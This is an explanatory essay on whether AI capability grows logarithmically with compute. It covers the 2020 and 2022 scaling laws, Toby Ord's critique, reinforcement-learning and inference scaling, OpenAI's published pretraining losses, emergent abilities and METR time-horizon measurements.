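# Is AI capability logarithmic in compute?

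## What do the scaling laws say that extra compute buys?

Scaling laws are formulas, derived from experiments, that relate an AI model's performance to the resources that went into it. The main resource is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summarized the laws in a short essay, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the compute used each time a model runs. If a tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one step, the next step requires another tenfold increase. Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment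 to stop soon.

Taken literally, Altman's two claims imply that each extra dollar spent on AI would eventually return more than the one before. If intelligence I equals log C, where C is resources, and value grew only exponentially with I, value would be a fixed power of C. Altman claims that value grows faster than that, so it would eventually outgrow every fixed power of C. He cites the scaling laws for the logarithm, but his essay gives no measurements of the value of intelligence. The scaling laws relate compute to a quantity called loss, not directly to intelligence, and the relationship is not quite logarithmic.

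### Loss, logarithms and power laws

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model shown "I really like", where the token that actually follows is "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the model's overall loss is the average across all the tokens in a test text. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of it. Researchers also call the average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A loss of 1.94, which comes up again below, means the model is, on average, about as unsure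 as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Returns are logarithmic when multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. In a power law, doing so multiplies the output by a fixed factor instead. The numbers below are invented, except for the exponent in the last column, which comes from the 2020 scaling law.

| Compute | Logarithmic returns (10 points per tenfold) | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Power law for loss, exponent −0.05 |
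| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 316 | 2.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 10,000 | 2.00 |

The last two columns are both power laws, so their shape depends almost entirely on the exponent. With an exponent as small as −0.05, the curve is close to logarithmic over a short range of compute, but the gains shrink over a longer one. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.43, and the sixth lowers it by 0.24. The logarithm of the loss falls by the same amount each time. Altman's formula therefore fits this law exactly if intelligence means the negative log of the loss, but slightly overstates the gains from compute if intelligence means the drop in loss.

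### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied model size, data and compute, and measured the loss on unseen text. When no other factor was limiting, the loss fell as the −0.076 power of the number of parameters, the −0.095 power of the number of training tokens, and the −0.050 power of compute, provided they divided the compute well between model size and data. The compute trend held over a 100-million-fold range, with each doubling of compute lowering the loss by about 3.4%.

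Two years later a team at DeepMind revised the picture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The middle term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the last is the extra loss from training on finite data.

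The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both by a little over three times. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the gap to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs. Hoffmann's team argued that the loss partway through a run was therefore worse than a run planned for that length would have achieved, which made training on little data look less effective than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by Tomer Porian and colleagues, reproduced the gap and traced it mainly to other causes: how the 2020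 study counted the compute of a model's last layer, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start of a run, and training settings that it did not adjust to the size of the model. Hoffmann's team tested their recipe with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a large range of tasks. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.94 and Gopher's at 1.99. Although this difference is small, the same formula implies that a well-planned run could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute.

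Later work has changed the constants in both laws more than their shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and disputed the reported confidence intervals. Its refit raised the floor E to about 1.82 and the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reported renewed confidence in the law as a guide. None of the constants carries over to a model with different data or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still rates loss highly as a research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. That forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model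 for outputs that score well.

### Ord's scaling paradox

AI companies took the scaling laws as a reason to build larger models, but the philosopher Toby Ord thought they showed terrible returns. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from a chart of the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model on a hard mathematics contest for school students. Accuracy rises in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. When a method needs exponentially more resources for linear gains, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that it is close to brute force.

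Ord points out that the 2020 graphs, in which loss appears to fall steadily, have axes cropped so that any power law would run from corner to corner. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the exponent of 0.05 implies that the compute required is C = k × accuracy^20. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 20 doublings of compute. The required compute grows more slowly than it would if it were exponential in accuracy, but the powers that computer scientists meet in tractable problems are rarely higher than 3.

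In Ord's view, better algorithms do not overcome the diminishing returns, because they lower the constant k but leave the exponent at 20. He uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together, these mean that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, grew about twelvefold a year. The distinction between constant and exponent is sound, but k falls by a factor of three every year, not just once. At twelvefold a year, effective compute increases a millionfold in about five and a half years. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that diminishing returns appear as rising costs for hardware, power and engineering, and that progress continues only while efficiency keeps improving.

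*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that much algorithmic progress depends on scale and raises the exponent, so it saves more compute for larger models. If that is right, Ord's claim about algorithms is too strong.

The most recent figures can't show how much of the fall in loss comes from extra compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. But the chart plots loss against date, and as Raschka complains, nobody outside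 OpenAI has seen it plotted against training compute. More compute, a lower constant in the scaling law or a better exponent would each produce the same acceleration.

Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive. Users could tell that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each much better than the last, though each took about 70 times the compute of the one before. Companies had a lot of room to raise spending, and the potential reward, perhaps the replacement of more than half of human labour, could justify spending enormous sums. Ord also concedes that "the real-world impacts may scale much better" than the technical measures do, and that if financial returns grow faster than spending, a few firms will rationally invest all they can. Altman's position is similar. He agrees that the curve is flat, but he states as an observation that the real-world impacts scale better, which Ord treats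 only as a possibility.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable. However much a reader knows, they can't be sure which number will follow "my favourite number is" in a stranger's letter. The E in Hoffmann's formula estimates this irreducible loss at 1.69. Under the formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because half of that is 0.97, which is below the irreducible loss.

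Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Lu shows that choosing the best N and D for each compute budget turns the formula into L = E + K/C^κ, where K is a constant and κ = ab/(a + b). Hoffmann's exponents give κ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the removable part, K/C^κ, therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues give the same figure. The 2024 refit lowers the factor to about 50.

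So Ord's twentieth power becomes a power of about six and a half. That is still steep by the standard Ord borrows from computer science, but a factor of 90 is about four orders of magnitude smaller than a factor of a million, and growth of twelvefold a year would reach it in less than two years. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula has no floor, but they already wrote that the trend must level off because language has some irreducible randomness. They suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and thought that even a small decrease in it could mean a significant gain in quality.

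Ord has one more piece of evidence. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes a pure power law is a straight line, and the curve of best losses in Hoffmann's paper bends, flattening as compute grows. Ord infers that the compute needed for better accuracy grows faster than any polynomial, which would make the 2022 results worse than those of 2020. But a floor bends the line too. These values follow from Hoffmann's constants:

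| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Removable part | Apparent exponent of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 3.54 | 1.85 | −0.080 |
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.91 | −0.054 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.45 | −0.032 |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 | −0.018 |

The apparent exponent is the slope someone would measure at that point if they ignored the floor. It shrinks by more than three quarters, although the removable part keeps falling by about half for every hundredfold increase in compute. It passes through Kaplan's −0.05 at around 2 × 10^20 FLOP, within the range of the 2020 experiments, but the two teams used different text, so the match is only suggestive. If the floor fully explains the small exponent, Ord is right about the total loss, but the point matters little. Halving the total loss from its value at 10^18 FLOP would take about a billion times the compute, and no amount of compute would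 halve it from its value at 10^20. Halving the removable part always takes about 90 times the compute.

The floor, E, may not explain everything. In the formula, the best model size for a given budget follows an exact power law, and E has no influence on it, because adding a constant to a curve does not shift its lowest point. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues observed that the best size grew more slowly at the top of their range. They left this for future work, noting that the best models for large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated. The slowdown mostly concerns how to divide compute between model size and data, but it could also be a symptom of removable loss getting harder to reduce. If κ fell from 0.154 to 0.12, for example, each halving of the removable loss would take about 320 times the compute, and the compute needed per halving would be rising with scale, as Ord claims.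 Hoffmann and colleagues report no such decline, and the later refit raised κ to about 0.18.

A weakness in both calculations is that nobody can observe the floor. Researchers extrapolate it from models with higher losses, and small errors in the estimate matter a lot when a model's loss is close to the floor. A model with a loss of 1.94 could fall by another 0.25 if the floor is 1.69, but only by 0.12 if it is 1.82.

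### Why a power law?

Researchers have not agreed on a derivation of these curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes, not as a universal theorem. Two theories explain why a power law should appear at all, but they give the small exponent different meanings.

*Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), by Yasaman Bahri, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, bases its explanation on the geometry of the data. If you map a region's temperature by placing thermometers and estimating the values between them, halving the gaps takes twice as many thermometers along a road, four times as many across a field, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Parameters or training examples correspond to the thermometers, and d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary.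 If the loss shrinks as the fourth power of the gap, as it does in a simple case where the model joins its points with straight pieces, the loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters or examples. Hoffmann's 0.34 would then correspond to about 12 dimensions and Kaplan's 0.076 to about 53. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that such exponents may very roughly reflect the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. The theory supports Ord's view of algorithms, because the exponent depends on the data and a better method would change it only by finding a simpler description of the same text.

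Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), suppose instead that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that models learn the most often needed skills first. If the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, then a model with the ten most common skills still has about 6% of the removable loss left, and a model with a hundred has about 0.6%. Ten times the skills leave a tenth of the loss, which is a power law. Learning the fiftieth skill produces a sudden improvement on a test of that skill, but it removes only about 0.02% of the original removable loss, so total loss appears to fall smoothly. To match real text, the frequencies would have to fall off more gently, and then ten times the skills would remove about half of the remaining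 loss.

Here the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the loss falls more slowly only because the new skills are rare. The loss curve can therefore flatten while the model keeps learning new skills at a good rate, although this doesn't establish how valuable those skills are.

Michaud's team built an artificial task out of many small puzzles with frequencies of this kind, and their networks learned the puzzles one at a time while the total loss followed a power law. In real language models they found some tokens whose loss dropped abruptly as the models grew, and others whose loss fell gradually. The simplest version of the theory explains how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve better than it predicts how steep the curve will be. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, rare skills require a disproportionate amount of data, and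 the data exponent should be a/(1 + a), which is smaller than the parameter exponent a. Hoffmann's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 in the original fit. But Kaplan's data exponent is larger than his parameter exponent, at 0.095 against 0.076, and the 2024 refit also has a larger exponent for data.

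## Has adding compute stopped paying off?

In late 2024, people in the AI industry began to report that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than they had hoped. The news site The Information reported in November that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December, he pointed to a shortage of data. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive to run, and cheaper OpenAI models trained to reason at length beat it on hard mathematics and programming problems.

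The scaling laws predicted roughly this, a smaller improvement. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, whereas Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is only a little over half as large as a seventyfold one, and with the 2020 exponent of 0.05, it lowers the loss by 11%. So GPT-4.5 doesn't by itself show that the law had stopped holding.

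Those who saw a real shortfall disagreed about its cause. If Sutskever was right about data, Hoffmann's formula describes the result. When the number of training tokens is fixed, making the model larger does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from finite data. A true plateau would be worse, because more data would not help either. Or OpenAI may simply have got the engineering wrong. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Raschka holds that pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring next to reinforcement learning (RL), which got most of the attention.

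RL was certainly better value than more pretraining at the time. Toby Ord shows why in an October 2025 essay, using OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Suppose RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1, and ten times as much RL added 10% for o3. Total training costs then rose by about 9%. Ord estimates that the gain was equal to letting o1 generate three times as many tokens per answer, which would have tripled the cost of every use. Ten times as much pretraining would have raised the training cost about tenfold.

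### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, which grows as the model reasons for longer before answering. In both, accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covered about two orders of magnitude.

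A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because accuracy rose about half as much with RL compute, matching the gain from a threefold increase in inference compute takes about a tenfold increase in RL compute, and matching the gain from a hundredfold increase takes about a 10,000-fold increase.

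Ord checked this against a later chart that extends the RL trend to o3. As RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, close to the predicted rate. GPT-5 also fits the trend, but it isn't an independent test, because Ord infers that it had ten times the RL compute of o3 from the fact that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match it on programming and science benchmarks.

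The straight lines can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the odds of a correct answer have no upper limit. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies them by four. Each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubles them, both on the o1 chart and over the longer range up to o3. The two-to-one ratio between inference and RL therefore holds in odds as well as in percentage points, although the trend that looks logarithmic in accuracy is a power law in odds.

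Ord also estimates that RL would need about a million times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much pretraining compute, which is roughly the step between one numbered GPT model and the next. He starts from two earlier estimates, which suggest that matching that gain takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and then doubles the orders of magnitude for RL. Part of the reason RL needs more is that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, while in RL it may get a single score for a long answer. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

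This inefficiency hardly mattered while RL was a tiny part of the cost of training. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, using ten times as much RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive, and the next tenfold increase raises the total cost nearly tenfold. Ord estimated that AI companies had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would take about a million data centres the size of the one that trained it, and five years of the world's electricity.

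I find the two-to-one ratio more convincing than the factor of a million.

The ratio comes from two charts that agree, but both are based on one company's early methods and one kind of contest. The factor of a million comes from multiplying that ratio by estimates from quite different tasks; one, by Andy Jones, comes from programs that play the board game Hex. Both figures also assume the RL method stays the same, and a better method would need less compute for the same result.

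Meanwhile, measured ability was improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best.

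The acceleration may not last. One of the three measures is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it half the time. A LessWrong post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that the time horizon's recent rise came from RL catching up with the scale of pretraining. If that boost ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

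### The cost of agents' work

Training is a one-off cost, but a company pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord has asked whether the cost of work by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grows faster than the length of the tasks. He divides the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need for it. This hourly rate would stay the same if cost grew in proportion to length. Ord finds signs that it is rising, and writes that "the hourly costs for some models are now close to human costs". A record time horizon might therefore show what an agent can do at a price that few customers would pay.

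There is little evidence that adding compute has stopped producing gains, and Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the cost of inference on these tasks doubles faster than the time horizon, which would mean that the cost per hour of task length is rising.

But the price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. One rough estimate has the price of using a model of fixed ability falling by 90% a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times as much with an agent as with a person would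 cost the same with either after two years. This is compatible with Ord's finding, because the newest ability can get more expensive while last year's gets cheaper. Rising costs at the frontier would then delay the use of new abilities by a year or two, but not prevent it.

### Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Ord thought AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to use it. In February 2026, he took a more moderate position. He predicted that scaling's contribution to AI progress will roughly halve and that progress will slow appreciably from 2027, but said someone may still find a new way to scale.

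This forecast concerns only the contribution of compute, not the other sources of progress. For example, Ord's earlier essay "The Scaling Paradox" estimates that compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year. If the contribution of compute, measured in orders of magnitude, were halved, compute would grow twofold a year instead of fourfold. Effective compute would then grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress on a logarithmic scale would be a little over a quarter slower.

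Ord also doesn't expect AI to stall. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

### The loss starts falling again

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models, which are direct evidence about the supposed plateau. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it. The losses were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and notable mathematics results begin at about 0.76. These losses are equivalent to a choice among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, respectively. They aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, which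 was measured on different text.

The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the series and put the break between them, the start of the sevenfold acceleration, in February 2026. If the series is sound, pretraining at OpenAI stalled for a long time but had not reached a limit.

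The stall also shows how much progress came from outside pretraining. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from RL, and Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that improvements outside pretraining account for about half of recent progress, at least among open models.

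Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. It also raises a problem with tokens, because OpenAI adopted a larger vocabulary of them with GPT-4o in 2024. The average token now covers more text and is harder to predict, so without a correction, later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. This could account for some of the flat stretch, but not for the steep fall in 2026, because OpenAI changed the vocabulary almost two years before the break. A larger share of code in the training data might explain the fall, since it would improve a model's predictions of code more than its predictions of other text.

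gw accepts the fall but not the idea of a lasting acceleration. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then quickly scaled up on computers it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. From 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 is about 0.06 a year, which is more than twice METR's slow rate and well under half its fast one.

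In a note on 5 December, METR researchers offered another hypothesis, this one to explain why two capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A capability index partly reflects that skill, but pretraining loss does not. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

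### More compute or a better curve

Using more compute with the same methods and data can lower the loss by moving along a scaling curve. Better methods or data can shift the curve, giving a lower loss for the same compute. Only the first kind of improvement is a return on compute as scaling laws define it.

By the first route alone, OpenAI might have needed about 37 times as much compute to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. That figure is (0.91/0.76)^20, which assumes an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss. It is only an illustration, because nobody has published the exponent or the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 for the reducible loss, the increase is about 19-fold if the irreducible loss is 0.5, 74-fold if it is 0.6, and 3,500-fold if it is 0.7.

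Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured shifts of the curve directly, though only with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Ho and colleagues found a rate of nearly threefold a year.

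Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't detect. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. But if data is the main source of progress, a version of Sutskever's worry still applies, because selecting better text from one internet can only help so much. Text written by AI models might extend the supply. Patel and Han did not test this, but say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

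Some signs suggest that the curve has shifted a lot at the frontier too. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A December 2026 statement attributed to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish puts most of the Claude models released that year below 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, so if the statement is accurate, most of these far more capable models used less than five times GPT-4's compute. With the exponent of 0.05, five times the compute would have lowered GPT-4's loss only from 0.91 to about 0.84.

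## Does a small gain on a log scale mean a small gain in ability?

In a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that the last small reductions in a language model's loss may require the abilities that matter most. A model learning to predict text first learns which letters and words are common, then spelling, then grammar. These simple patterns account for most of the fall in loss. The remaining loss comes partly from words that depend on who knows what in a story, or on whether an argument holds. Once a model has learned the simple patterns, it has to predict such words correctly to improve much further.

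These places have little effect on the loss because it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 states the conclusion of a difficult argument, and a new model gives the right conclusion a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%. The average loss falls by ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a chart.

Gwern's argument shows that a tiny fall in loss can hide a large gain in ability, but not that it usually does, because a model could lower its loss just as much by memorizing some obscure surnames. In Pachocki's series, the loss fell by only about a sixth between GPT-4 and the first models with notable mathematics results. This fits Gwern's argument, although the later models also had far more RL. No one predicted the mathematics results from the loss curve. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that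 nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Sudden jumps and partial credit

Benchmarks once seemed to show that abilities arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training), and then improved sharply. If abilities really appeared like this, we could not predict them from a smooth loss curve.

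Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the jumps. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, its performance improved smoothly with scale. In one large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

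A small gain in accuracy per step can produce a large gain in accuracy on whole answers. If an answer takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets 11% of answers right. At 90% per step it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%, so the last five points per step add 25 points on whole answers.

Wei responded that people often want exactly what the harsh score measures. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and 37 is not nearly as good. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later found jumps that remain even with partial credit. They compared models by loss instead of size, and on some tests performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold.

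Which score matters depends on what people do with a partly right answer. A programmer who checks every line benefits from each extra correct step, but one who hands over a whole project needs every step to be correct. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that top Epoch's capability index. If an employer can't use work below that standard, years of rising scores may have made little difference to them, and the next small rise could be very useful.

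### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is based on whole tasks. To find an agent's 50% horizon, METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, then runs the agent on the same tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for three 2025 models: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, even a METR researcher finds their own mid-January forecasts for 2026 already much too conservative about software engineering.

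Horizons for the newest models are much less certain than the 2025 figures because the test tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the models' limits. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. If the horizon grew tenfold a year from GPT-5's level, it would pass eight hours in under seven months. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, but thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also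 getting harder to measure.

Measured ability also depends on the scoring method. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

### Why fewer errors mean much longer tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and it can't repair a mistake. It completes the task with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate q and taking logarithms gives

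n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e).

With a 1% error rate per step, a model can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it can complete one of about 693 steps half the time. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore makes the task ten times as long. When the error rate e is small, the number of steps n is close to 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

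*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests give a false impression of slowing progress. As accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, the horizon doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. If an agent's economic value depends on the length of task it can finish, as human pay often depends on time worked, investment might still pay off when accuracy has almost stopped rising.

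However, this growth is exponential in time, not in compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that once a model is fairly accurate, its error rate on a question is roughly the removable loss per token times the number of tokens in the answer. Halving the error rate, and so doubling the horizon, then takes about 90 times the training compute. At that rate, ten times the compute lengthens the horizon by only about 40%, and twelvefold annual growth in effective compute lengthens it by about half each year. METR measured threefold annual growth in the horizon, and later tenfold. Compounding can therefore turn small gains into larger ones, but the pretraining law alone implies much slower growth than METR measured. RL and longer reasoning probably supplied much of the difference.

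#### Where real models depart from the formula

Sinha's team also tested the assumption that every step carries the same risk. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All except the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink, but the team didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

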